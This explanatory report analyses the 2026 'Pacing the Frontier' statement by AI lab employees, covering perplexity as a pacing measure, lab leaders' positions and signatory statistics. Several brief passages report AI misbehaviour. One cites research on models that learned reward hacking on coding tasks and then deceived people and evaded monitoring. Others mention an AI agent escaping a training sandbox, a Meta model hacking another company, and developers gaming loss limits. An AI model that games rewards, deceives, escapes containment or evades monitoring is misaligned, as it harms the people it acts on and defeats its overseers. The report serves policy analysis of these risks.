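where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e^L. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. Lower is better for both measures, and a developer can calculate them cheaply for any model.

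Kaplan, whose 2020 work was about how loss falls as models grow, called it "an excellent research tool". He published Anthropic's loss curve from the first Claude to the latest internal models, a kind of data that companies rarely release. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, noted that only the shape of this curve, not its values, can be compared with OpenAI's, because each company tests on its own data in its own units.

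He mainly objects that loss doesn't measure anything a model learns after pretraining. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks such as programming and receives rewards for success. The table shows his examples from OpenAI. The loss figures come from *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026), a Chinese article about his post. The scores come from an internal Anthropic index that combines many capabilities.

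| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower overall. If companies had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, they would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Between Anthropic's own Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the loss also barely changed, while the score rose from 130 to 140.

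These examples are persuasive, but they all come from 2024 and early 2025, when companies were first using reinforcement learning on a large scale and one would expect the two measures to diverge most. Over longer periods the two have moved together, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, observed that loss has held up well while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Pachocki had also acknowledged that perplexity misses advances outside pretraining and proposed using it with other measurements.

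Kaplan also thought that companies could cheat. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), he argued that a developer could adjust its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable, at almost no cost. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) had raised the same problem two days earlier in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. In their example, a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. The model would be very bad at predicting ordinary text containing a Z, so its perplexity would be high enough to comply with the limit.

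His last objection is that if companies could not improve pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned models. In reinforcement learning, a model learns whatever earns the reward, including tricks its developers didn't intend. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and Kaplan said there was evidence that faulty ones had contributed to some recent incidents. In research from November 2025, the company found that models that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring in other situations. A badly chosen limit could therefore leave companies with models that are about as capable but harder to trust.

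Faisal summed up Kaplan's answer as "the brake would not work", which is too strong. Kaplan wanted to keep loss as one measure and add three more: a model's overall capability once training is complete, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Larsen and colleagues also concluded that a perplexity limit would be better than nothing and could form part of a larger system. The additional measures would close the gap that o3 exposed, but they are harder to define than loss, and for now each company would calculate them itself.

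## OpenAI's signatories, without Sam Altman

OpenAI endorsed the statement, and its two most senior researchers signed it. Chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman did not, although Altman said that OpenAI had helped with the wording. Of the four big companies, only OpenAI endorsed the statement without its chief executive signing it.

### Who signed

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, is listed second in the first-day copy of *Pacing the Frontier*. He led the development of GPT-4 and became chief scientist in 2024, when Ilya Sutskever left. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, runs the company's research with him, and any agreement to pace the frontier would restrict that work.

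Saachi Jain signed as head of safety. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, gave no title. Neither did Joshua Achiam, whom thezvi identifies as the former head of mission alignment. Co-founder Wojciech Zaremba signed from the OpenAI Foundation and co-founder John Schulman from Thinking Machines, but no co-founder who still works at the company itself is among the first-day signatories.

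Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, worked in the White House in 2025 and helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. In a post that thezvi reproduced, Ball wrote that he did not know whether or when it might be necessary to slow AI development, but that there had to be a plan for how to do it and that failing to make one "would be negligent".

Someone who sees only a 5% chance that the world will need a slowdown can still accept Ball's argument, as long as planning is a small burden compared with improvising in an emergency. The argument also depends on the plan itself being harmless. Achiam was less sure of that, and hoped that the tools would not be "expansive or excessive". A government that has the means to slow AI might use them too early or for other purposes, and Ball does not address this in his short post.

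Achiam thought the request deserved serious consideration, so The Decoder went too far in using his comment to show that signing doesn't mean agreement. In one respect he went further than Ball, writing that many frontier capabilities are dual-use (able to serve harmful as well as beneficial purposes) in a way that "may justify pacing at this point".

### Altman's support without a signature

Altman's name is not in the first-day copy, and The Standard's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare leaders warn* said that he did not sign. He could have signed later, but no later report appears to mention it.

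His support for pacing is much better documented. In an interview on the podcast *Invest Like the Best*, released the same day as the statement, he said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to "harden" around new levels of capability. According to Axios, he called the Hugging Face breach the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. The Standard understood him to mean that developers might have to slow down voluntarily. This goes beyond the statement, whose signatories asked only for the means to slow down.

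The next day, Altman told reporters on Capitol Hill that he had talked with White House officials about the need to pace AI as models become more capable. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*, he mainly used those meetings to preview Astra, OpenAI's next and most powerful family of models.

He also told the reporters about OpenAI's part in the drafting. Axios reported in one article that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language, and in the other that OpenAI researchers had. If the company took part officially, it later endorsed a text it had helped write, and the statement is less purely a message from employees than it appears. A few researchers commenting on a draft in a personal capacity would hardly affect the statement's independence. Both articles rely on Altman's account, which they paraphrase, and neither identifies any phrase that came from OpenAI.

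OpenAI's endorsement left out the signatories' warning that AI systems could outrun people's ability to control them. Unlike the statement, it called for the US government to lead the work, not just support an international effort, and for the open-source community to take part.

That last addition fits with OpenAI's support for a letter in favour of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had rallied OpenAI and other companies behind that letter four days before the statement appeared. Axios wrote that Altman was "trying to occupy both sides of the divide". The two positions are hard to combine because developers can't recall or monitor an open-weight model after releasing it. They don't strictly contradict each other, since an agreement could limit how capable open-weight models may be.

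Altman does not appear to have explained publicly why he didn't sign, and his stated views don't suggest a reason. Axios reported that he wants governments, rather than any one company, to hold the tools and make the decisions through democratic processes, and the signatories had also turned to the government.

Altman signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement in May 2023, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, so he does not avoid open letters in general. Fortune (2023) reported that he had criticised that spring's letter calling for a six-month pause because it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". The 2026 statement did not call for a pause, so this objection wouldn't apply to it.

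OpenAI's endorsement probably matters more than Altman's signature would have, because the company decides which models it trains. But by signing, Altman would have accepted the statement's premises, including the "real risk" of losing control. As of 28 July, neither he nor the company had accepted them.

### From an international body to global standards

Altman's absence from the list is poor evidence that he opposed the idea, because he had already asked for more than the signatories did. In June, on the Monday after Anthropic published its paper on recursive self-improvement, he and Pachocki called for an international organisation to oversee AI development. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*, they wanted it to make coordinated action possible, "including slowing frontier development when needed". Seven weeks later, of the two, only Pachocki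 signed the statement, which called for the tools such an organisation would need.

OpenAI returned to the subject on 21 September in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. It proposed common measurements, rules for reporting incidents, and a mechanism to make national and international standards compatible. It wanted the United States to lead. Altman also asked the UN Security Council that month for shared standards for frontier AI.

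In the same document, OpenAI said that part of its first goal was to build an automated AI researcher. This is the kind of development the signatories had asked for tools to pace. OpenAI plans to work with the automated researcher on alignment and to find ways to keep people in the self-improvement loop. This could be a good use of such a system, but it also means that the company is hurrying to build a system whose development it may need to slow down. The plan is consistent only if the means to slow down exist before the automated researcher does.

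### Perplexity as a shared measure

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 22 November 2026) proposed the measure that Kaplan later criticised. Pachocki argued that the techniques in modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from a simpler process, in which a model learns to predict, or equivalently to compress, a very large body of data. If he is right, how well a model predicts should be a better measure of its underlying ability than any collection of separate tests.

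Perplexity measures that quality. Suppose a model is reading a program, and it gives the four tokens that actually come next probabilities of 90%, 50%, 80% and 10%. The surprise at each token is the negative natural logarithm of its probability:

- −ln 0.9 = 0.11
- −ln 0.5 = 0.69
- −ln 0.8 = 0.22
- −ln 0.1 = 2.30

The average, 0.83, is the log-perplexity, the same quantity as the pretraining loss in Kaplan's post. The perplexity is e^0.83, or about 2.3, so the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice between 2.3 equally likely tokens.

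The fourth token accounts for about 70% of the total surprise. If a better model gave it a probability of 20% and changed nothing else, the log-perplexity would fall to 0.66 and the perplexity to 1.9. Once a model predicts the easy tokens well, it can improve its score only on the hard ones, and predicting those may require inferring what the program is for.

Pachocki also published OpenAI's own scores. He acknowledged that they would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position, but thought the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this. His essay supported that reasoning with a link to *We Must Pace the Frontier* by Dario Amodei, a rival who also signed the letter.

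The log-perplexities in the table come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the other columns are calculated from them. The typical probability is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigned to the correct tokens. The last column is the number of bits per token that an ideal compression program would need using the model's predictions.

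| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | 1.43 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | 1.31 |
| Model that began producing major mathematical results | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | 1.10 |
| Range where Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50% to 51% | 0.98 to 1.01 |

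The differences look small because they are averages per token, but they compound. Over 100 tokens, the model at 0.76 gives the actual text about ten billion times the probability that GPT-3.5 did. Even so, nobody can infer a particular ability from a particular score. Pachocki's expectation about the range from 0.68 to 0.70 is a forecast that OpenAI is much better placed to make than anyone outside it.

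The scores have also been falling faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data for the evaluation group METR. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. OpenAI would need almost three years to get from 0.76 to 0.70 at the earlier rate, but less than five months at the later one. The second line covers less than a year, so it is a weak basis for prediction, but it shows how quickly developers could reach a limit that seems far away.

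Perplexity reflects gains in efficiency that the most obvious alternative, a limit on computing power, would miss. For example, a developer could double its efficiency without breaching such a limit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quoted a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus and wasn't sure perplexity was the right metric for pacing. Tenobrus still preferred it to computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using that power more efficiently. Mowshowitz considered perplexity a good candidate for one measure among others.

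It also leaves a lot out. OpenAI acknowledged that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through intermediate steps before answering, does not lower the model's perplexity. Kaplan's December reply mainly discussed such gains after pretraining.

Verification is a separate problem. OpenAI tests its models on a fixed set of text from its own codebase, which it keeps out of their training. Public text would be a worse test because a model could score well by memorising it. But The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) pointed out that under this system each company would grade itself on its own private code. The outside evaluators whom Altman agreed to admit in September could run the test if OpenAI gave them access to the code.

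### The limits of 30 November

Eight days after Pachocki's essay, Altman and Brockman proposed a use for such a measure in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that it was imperative to continue building smarter AI, but that there were also reasons to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They used "superintelligence" to mean AI that far exceeds human ability.

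Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, quoted their two principles. The first is that there should be "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. The second is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

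Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity for tracking progress, calling it OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". Developers might agree on a score, and a company whose next model was likely to beat it would first have to show that its safeguards were good enough. Altman and Brockman wanted the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. This is sensible, because a company needs to see what its models are doing before it can demonstrate most other things about them.

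They also committed to giving up on superintelligence altogether if building it meant that people lost control of their own future, and they thought every frontier lab should be willing to do the same. Altman now put his name to the concern about control that OpenAI had left out of its July endorsement.

The proposal lacks most of what would make it enforceable. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Altman and Brockman did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies complied, or what would happen to one that didn't. Downes called the post "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That fairly describes its immediate effect, since companies can't be held to an unspecified limit. But the second principle would put the burden of proof on the developer, which would be a serious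 restriction if someone set the limit and enforced it.

The measure doesn't quite match the first principle either. Pachocki's scale could use perplexity to show that one model predicts code better than the last, but developers would still need another way to decide how much more capable than people the model was.

Altman and Brockman were also vague about who should decide. In July Altman had wanted government to make the decisions. In November he and Brockman asked AI companies to agree on limits and wrote that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. The Rupture Brief noted that they named no government overseer. Amodei's proposals that autumn, which included embedded evaluators, were more specific about this.

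Altman and Brockman's best argument for shared rules came from OpenAI's experience. In September, the company paused the training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a training sandbox. They wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost" but gave no figure.

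## Signatories at Google, Meta and smaller labs

Google and Meta did not endorse the statement, although DeepMind's chief strategy officer and Meta's chief scientist signed it. Only a handful of people from other companies signed, but several of them run their labs or direct the research there.

Neither Google nor Meta seems to have endorsed the statement later. SmarterX's *OpenAI, Meta, Google and More Just Asked Washington to Slow AI Down*, which appeared after the list had passed 1,300 names, still mentioned official support only from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Axios, Google and Meta had both signed Nvidia's letter in favour of open-weight models four days before the statement came out. A general policy of staying out of such debates therefore can't explain their apparent lack of endorsement.

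### Google

Jasjeet Sekhon's signature is the most surprising from Google, because a chief strategy officer has to think about how the lab competes, and the statement asks for a way to restrain that competition. Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026) noted that Google's official account had said nothing, though Sekhon's name was already on the website. Sekhon signed as an individual and Google had taken no position, so the article goes too far in concluding that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were on the same side.

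Anca Dragan, the vice president who leads AI safety and alignment at DeepMind, signed the letter. Rohin Shah, who leads research there on the safety of very capable systems, signed without a title. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team, also signed. In a post that thezvi reproduced, Nanda wrote that companies have incentives to move as fast as they can despite risks. He thought it was obviously good to prepare the option of a coordinated change of pace, since one might be necessary and would be hard to arrange. Other well-known safety researchers at Google signed too, including Victoria Krakovna, Mary Phuong and Tom Everitt.

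Google's best-known signatories mostly work on safety. Nolan and thezvi both picked out prominent signatories from each company, but neither named anyone who runs the development of Gemini, Google's main family of models. By contrast, the top scientist at each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta signed the letter.

Shane Legg's signature would partly fill this gap. He co-founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and is its chief scientist for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. His name is not in the first-day copy of *Pacing the Frontier*, but Notebookcheck named him as a signatory on 30 July, and SmarterX later did too. thezvi had not mentioned him on 29 July, when the list had 1,224 names. If Notebookcheck is right, Legg was probably one of the next 69 people to sign.

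Legg probably signed, but the Notebookcheck and SmarterX articles are not strong enough evidence to be sure. Notebookcheck made at least one mistake about the signatories. It attributed a comment about the security tests CyberGym and ExploitGym to Ilya Sutskever, but the statement's website credits it to Meta's Dawn Song. SmarterX may have taken Legg's name from an earlier report instead of checking the list.

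### Hassabis and the standards body

Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, is not listed in the first-day copy, and no later report appears to name him as a signatory. But two weeks earlier he had publicly proposed an organisation that could coordinate a slowdown. Stephanie Chan, the Google research scientist who raised the antitrust problem, named him in her comment as one of the prominent leaders who support being able to slow down.

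In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* on 14 July, Hassabis asked the United States to set up a standards body for the most advanced models. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded organisation that regulates brokerage firms under federal supervision. The new body would choose benchmarks and update them regularly. Any organisation whose model scored above certain thresholds would count as a frontier lab, and smaller start-ups and university groups would be exempt.

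Frontier labs would share new models with the body for up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories to test whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. It could also look for signs of AI agents deceiving people or trying to get around their safeguards. These reviews would be voluntary at first. Once the tests proved reliable, every frontier model, including foreign and open-weight models, would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the US market.

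Fortune (2026) called the idea politically astute. It wrote that companies would submit models at least 30 days before release, which would guarantee reviewers a minimum amount of time, whereas Hassabis's "up to 30 days" limits how long they have.

The body would need expensive experts and a lot of computing power, so most of its money would come from the industry, which creates an obvious conflict of interest. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis said he wanted independent members to have a majority on the board, which his essay doesn't specify. He also wanted the body to eventually develop its own secret tests, so labs couldn't train their models to pass them. Amodei had proposed a government agency more like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block unsafe models.

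Hassabis gave slowing AI down a single clause, saying the body could respond to serious danger by "coordinating a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs". He didn't explain who would decide when the danger was serious enough, or how anyone would check that a lab had slowed down. The signatories wanted the government to help solve these problems, so signing would have suited his own plan. He does not seem to have explained why he didn't sign.

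His plan also has an important gap for automated AI research. The body would review models before release, but a company can use an unreleased model to build its successor. In its disclosure about the Hugging Face breach, which Nolan quoted, OpenAI described one of the two models involved as "an internal-only research prototype" that it had never intended to release, so a review before release would not have covered it. Brandon Houghton, an OpenAI employee who signed the statement, warned in his comment that rules that cover only public models could push the most advanced capabilities into private systems, where outsiders can't examine them.

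CNN reported that Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had endorsed the proposal. Hassabis told Axios that he had briefed the Trump administration and other lab leaders beforehand and hoped the body would be working by the end of the year. Companies gave up little by supporting the proposal, because they could join the voluntary stage and still argue later about whether the tests were good enough to become compulsory.

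### Meta

Shengjia Zhao worked on ChatGPT at OpenAI before he moved to Meta in 2025 and became chief scientist of its new AI lab. In his comment on the statement, he wrote that frontier labs were very close to AI that could "exceed even the best people on almost every metric of intelligence". This is a stronger claim than the statement's, which says only that companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.

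Zhao signed a request for the means to slow AI down, but he didn't mention pacing, governments or other companies in his comment. He expected unprecedented risks to society and safety, and asked only for responsible and thoughtful development.

Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment and risk, and Bo Li, a director of AI research there, signed without commenting. Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research and a specialist in computer security, gave the most detailed argument of anyone at Meta, and perhaps of anyone on the list.

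### Song's case for preparing early

Song first cited CyberGym and ExploitGym, work from her own field which had shown that AI agents could find and exploit flaws in real software. She said this could make large-scale cyberattacks possible if developers didn't add safeguards. She added that progress was accelerating, and that recursive self-improvement could make it outpace people's ability to understand and govern the systems.

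She thought that pacing might never be necessary, but that people should research, build and test it beforehand, as they would any critical infrastructure, because it was too hard to design well during a crisis. She did not conclude that anyone should slow down.

A good system would have to be international, because no lab or country can pace frontier development alone while others race ahead. It would also have to be measurable, with rigorous and transparent evaluations that others could verify. Song particularly wanted to avoid arbitrary thresholds that hold back innovation without capturing the real risk. Kaplan later gave an example of such a threshold, a limit that would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3.

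Finally, she distinguished building the system from using it. The tools must exist before anyone can decide to use them, but nobody knows whether or when pacing will become necessary. She wanted any decision to use them to require great caution, rigorous evidence and broad international consensus.

Like Dean Ball's case for planning, this is an argument for insurance. Suppose that p is the probability that the world will need to slow AI development, and L is the harm that a prepared slowdown would prevent compared with an improvised one. If preparation costs C, and the expected harm from someone misusing the tools is M, then preparing is worthwhile when

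pL > C + M

With p at 5%, L would have to be more than 20 times the sum of C and M. Someone who fears the loss of human control will easily accept that L is that large, but someone who expects governments to abuse the tools may not. Ball did not address M, while Song tried to keep it small by demanding evidence and consensus before anyone used the tools.

Song wanted the tools ready in advance because the decisive moment might arrive suddenly, but her safeguards of rigorous evidence and broad international consensus usually take a long time. Governments could have a well-tested way to slow AI and still fail to agree in time to use it. They could reduce this risk by negotiating the conditions for a slowdown in advance, as well as the tools. Song's comment is compatible with this, but she doesn't call for it, and agreeing on the conditions would be the most difficult part politically.

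### Zuckerberg on access to AI

On the day the statement appeared, Zuckerberg argued in a Wall Street Journal column, *The AI Future Is for Everyone* (2026), that the most important question about superintelligence was who would have access to it, and he feared that a few institutions would control it. According to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026), he called the balance of power "the foundation of safety" and rejected the idea that a small group of experts should decide what was best for society.

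Zuckerberg almost certainly didn't write his column as a reply to the petition, though Semafor presented it as disagreement and Huxiu wrote that he had published it in opposition. Heath (2026), in *Zuckerberg on his pro-AI manifesto*, reported that he had spent a month or two on a longer essay, which he wrote before the column. Meta declined to comment on the statement itself.

The column is mostly about who should have powerful AI, and Song's comment is mostly about how fast companies should build it. Governments could in principle slow the development of stronger models while everyone kept access to the existing ones.

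They disagree more directly on cybersecurity. Zuckerberg thought broad access to powerful systems would help solve the problem, as it had with open-source software, where many people can look for flaws and fix them. Song emphasised that the same abilities could help attackers. Who is right depends on how quickly defenders can repair the flaws that AI finds. Zuckerberg's argument is stronger for software with active maintainers than for a hospital's old computers that nobody updates.

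He made an exception for biological risks, and wanted governments and other institutions to coordinate on deploying advanced models responsibly. The signatories asked for similar cooperation, but the coordination he wanted applies to deployment and not to development inside a company.

Zuckerberg's fear of concentrated power is also a serious objection to pacing, because whoever can slow the leading AI companies has a great deal of power over them. Luke Drago, who works at the start-up Thinking Machines, signed despite sharing this fear. He wrote in his comment that many slowdown proposals would put control of AI into a few hands, and he wanted people to start early enough to design mechanisms that "don't let one actor own the future". A plan made hurriedly in an emergency would be more likely to concentrate power.

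Zuckerberg's longer essay, published on 10 August, made his disagreement with the signatories clearer. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, noted that the essay came days after one of Meta's models had hacked another company. Heath found its treatment of recursive self-improvement the most novel part. Zuckerberg assumed that once models could improve themselves, every competitive lab would have to devote a lot of computing power to self-improvement or fall behind. He wanted Meta, other labs and cloud providers to build enough computing capacity to stay competitive and still use the "significant majority" of their AI for people's own goals.

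This would help spread the benefits of AI, but it would not slow recursive self-improvement. If a company tripled its computing power and kept using 30% of it for self-improvement, it would put three times as much into self-improvement as before.

Zuckerberg also authorized a new independent committee of Meta's board to approve the company's safety criteria for releasing models and to audit whether the company followed them. Heath considered this a meaningful check but pointed out that Zuckerberg's special voting shares let him effectively choose the board. Like Hassabis's standards body, the committee is limited because its authority concerns releases. Paul Roetzer, who runs SmarterX, said that Meta had not voluntarily submitted its models for evaluation.

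### The smaller labs

John Schulman, the OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist of Thinking Machines, is listed first. He wanted to establish common knowledge, and he also hoped that labs would start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily before the US government became involved, which was more than the statement asked of companies. His suggestion was practical, since labs know how their own training works and could begin to test ways of measuring and verifying it. The exchange between Pachocki and Kaplan in the autumn about measuring models was an early example of such work.

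Inherent, a London start-up, was the only company besides Anthropic whose chief executive and top scientist both signed on the first day. Chief executive Tantum Collins left no comment, but chief scientist Edward Hughes gave a reason that few other signatories mentioned. He wrote that the benefits of AI depend on how many people use advanced systems together, which takes time to understand. He therefore thought slower progress towards automated AI research could lead to AI that was cooperative as well as self-improving. He was thinking about AI's effects on a whole society, which researchers can't fully discover by testing one model in a laboratory.

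Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence signed after the first day. The evidence for his signature is better than for Legg's, because Willison named him, as did Notebookcheck and SmarterX. His reasons are unknown, since Notebookcheck mistakenly attributed a comment by Song to him.

Sutskever's company is a good example of why the signatories wanted to pace development, not only releases. When he founded it in 2024, he planned to release nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. If he kept to that plan, Hassabis's standards body would have nothing from the company to review until the most dangerous part of the work was over.

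The other companies had only one signatory each. Ben Bariach signed from Microsoft and Adam Venis from Amazon, both without a job title. The signatories from Mistral, Imbue and humans& were anonymous. These signatures are almost no evidence of opinion within the companies. Microsoft and Amazon employ hundreds of thousands of people, most of whom don't work on frontier models. Both companies had also publicly supported the letter on open-weight models that summer.

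### xAI, the Chinese labs and other absences

The first-day copy lists nobody from xAI, which develops the Grok models and has been part of Elon Musk's SpaceX since February 2026. thezvi called it the only company "conspicuously missing". No later report appears to mention a signatory from xAI. People could sign anonymously, so fear of being named can't be the whole explanation. But anonymous entries still show an employer, and the first one from xAI might have attracted more attention inside the company than another from Google.

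How much a lab's absence from the signatories means depends partly on its size. If each employee independently has a 1% chance of signing, the probability that nobody signs at a lab with n employees is 0.99ⁿ. For a lab with 20 people this is about 82%, so a tiny start-up's absence means little. For a lab with 1,000 people it is about 1 in 23,000.

People don't decide independently whether to sign a letter, because colleagues persuade each other. A large lab could also easily have no signatories because the organisers knew nobody there. xAI's absence therefore suggests that something was different about the company, but it doesn't show whether staff disagreed with the statement, were afraid to sign it or were never invited. thezvi also referred to "what is left of" xAI, so the organisers may not have had many people to ask.

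Musk's own position doesn't help explain it. He signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, endorsed Hassabis's standards body in July 2026, and supported Amodei's plan to slow down in September. He, Hassabis and Zuckerberg are missing from the first-day copy, but only Zuckerberg published a substantially different answer to the problem the signatories raised.

The first-day copy also lists nobody from a Chinese lab, and none of the later reports mentions a signatory from one. This matters because Chinese companies were close to the frontier. Axios wrote that Kimi K3, a Chinese model released that summer, had reached frontier-level performance, and anyone could download its weights.

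Employees of Chinese labs had good reason not to sign the letter, even if they agreed with most of it. It was addressed to the US government, which was trying to limit China's access to advanced chips. A Chinese researcher who publicly asked the US to lead an effort to control AI could have got into serious trouble at home. The organisers also may not have approached anyone in China.

The absence is therefore poor evidence of what Chinese researchers think about pacing, but it shows how much the signatories had left to do. Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, thought coordination between American labs might be fairly straightforward and that an arms race with China was the much larger threat. Michael Thiessen, a software engineer at Google, was more hopeful and wrote that China had shown a desire to work together on safety. Neither the statement nor the list of signatories indicates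 what a Chinese company would agree to.

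## Engineers, researchers and anonymous signatories

More than a thousand of the 1,134 people who signed on the first day held no executive, founding or chief scientist post. Most of these were engineers and researchers, but salespeople, recruiters and a lawyer signed too. Nearly a quarter of all signatories withheld their names, and most who signed by name revealed little about their work.

### Job titles

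Of the 867 named signatories in the first-day copy of *Pacing the Frontier*, 383 (44%) gave no job title. Another 262 (30%) signed as "Member of Technical Staff", a title that Anthropic, OpenAI and several start-ups give to both engineers and researchers. The remaining 222 (26%) gave other titles.

About 36 signatories have job titles that mention safety or alignment, while nine work in sales, seven in pretraining, five in infrastructure and three in recruiting. One signatory, Ben Rossen, is an associate general counsel at OpenAI. Less expected signatories include a labour economist at OpenAI and a software engineer in Reality Labs, Meta's virtual reality division.

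These counts are minimums and are probably far too low. A search for "pretraining" would miss Nicholas Joseph, and one for "safety" would miss Jan Leike, Rohin Shah and Samuel Marks, who all lead safety research but gave no title.

Because of its gaps, the list doesn't show what share of the signatories work on safety. That matters because a critic could dismiss the statement as safety researchers asking for more time for their own field. But the list does show that some of the people who make models more capable signed too. Six of the seven signatories with pretraining in their titles work at OpenAI, and an agreement to slow AI development would directly restrict their work. Geoff Penington of OpenAI announced his signature in a post that thezvi reproduced. He wrote that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find, and "right now I kind of wish it was harder".

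Several signatories had watched AI take over parts of their own jobs. Alex Cloud, a Member of Technical Staff at Anthropic, commented that a year earlier he had written his own code and asked Claude for additions. He said he now writes no code and gives Claude high-level instructions, and that it runs experiments faster than he ever could.

Job titles are more informative at Meta, where hardly anyone is a "Member of Technical Staff". At least a dozen of the company's 52 named signatories work in AI safety, security, integrity or risk. The statement may have spread at Meta mainly through teams that already worked on these problems, although people on them may also have been more willing to sign by name.

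### Named and anonymous signatories

The table counts Jasjeet Sekhon under Google and Shengjia Zhao under Meta.

| Employer | Signatories | Anonymous | Share anonymous | Comments | Share who commented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 128 | 24% | 22 | 4% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 58 | 18% | 15 | 5% |
| Google | 192 | 67 | 35% | 16 | 8% |
| Meta | 63 | 11 | 17% | 14 | 22% |
| Elsewhere | 16 | 3 | 19% | 3 | 19% |
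| All | 1,134 | 267 | 24% | 70 | 6% |

Google employees who signed the letter were about twice as likely to do so anonymously as signatories from OpenAI or Meta. Sixty-seven of them signed anonymously; at OpenAI's rate, about 34 would have.

Whether a company endorsed the statement doesn't explain these differences well. Neither Google nor Meta endorsed it, yet Meta's rate was as low as OpenAI's. Meta's figure rests on only 11 people, so three people deciding differently would have moved it by about five percentage points. Anthropic is more puzzling because its chief executive signed and the company said it supported the petition, yet 128 employees withheld their names, more than the combined total at all the other companies except Google.

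Five anonymous signatories left comments, and none explained why they had stayed anonymous. Their comments were not obviously more critical than those of their named colleagues. One anonymous signatory from Anthropic was terrified that society was unprepared, and wrote that people inside the companies were debating whether AI would advance itself beyond human control "in two years or four". Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, an operations manager at Anthropic, signed by name and called building AI smarter than humans without knowing how to control it "an insane and suicidal thing to do". Swante Scholz of Google, who also signed by name, worried that his company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe much more likely.

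Signatories may also consider how people other than their employer will react. In the post that thezvi reproduced, Vie McCoy of OpenAI expected the signature to bother "my accelerationist followers", people who want AI to advance as fast as possible. McCoy signed by name anyway, so the post is evidence that signing can bring social disapproval, but not that people sign anonymously to avoid it.

Anonymity was much more common in an earlier letter by AI company employees. In February 2026, *We Will Not Be Divided* asked the leaders of Google and OpenAI to join Anthropic in refusing to let the Pentagon use AI for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. When Engadget reported on it, more than 450 people had signed, roughly half of them anonymously, and almost 400 of the signatories were from Google. More than 40% of the Google signatories must have been anonymous,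 even if everyone from OpenAI was. The lower rate in July is not surprising, since Pacing the Frontier asked for the government's help and the February letter urged employers to defy it.

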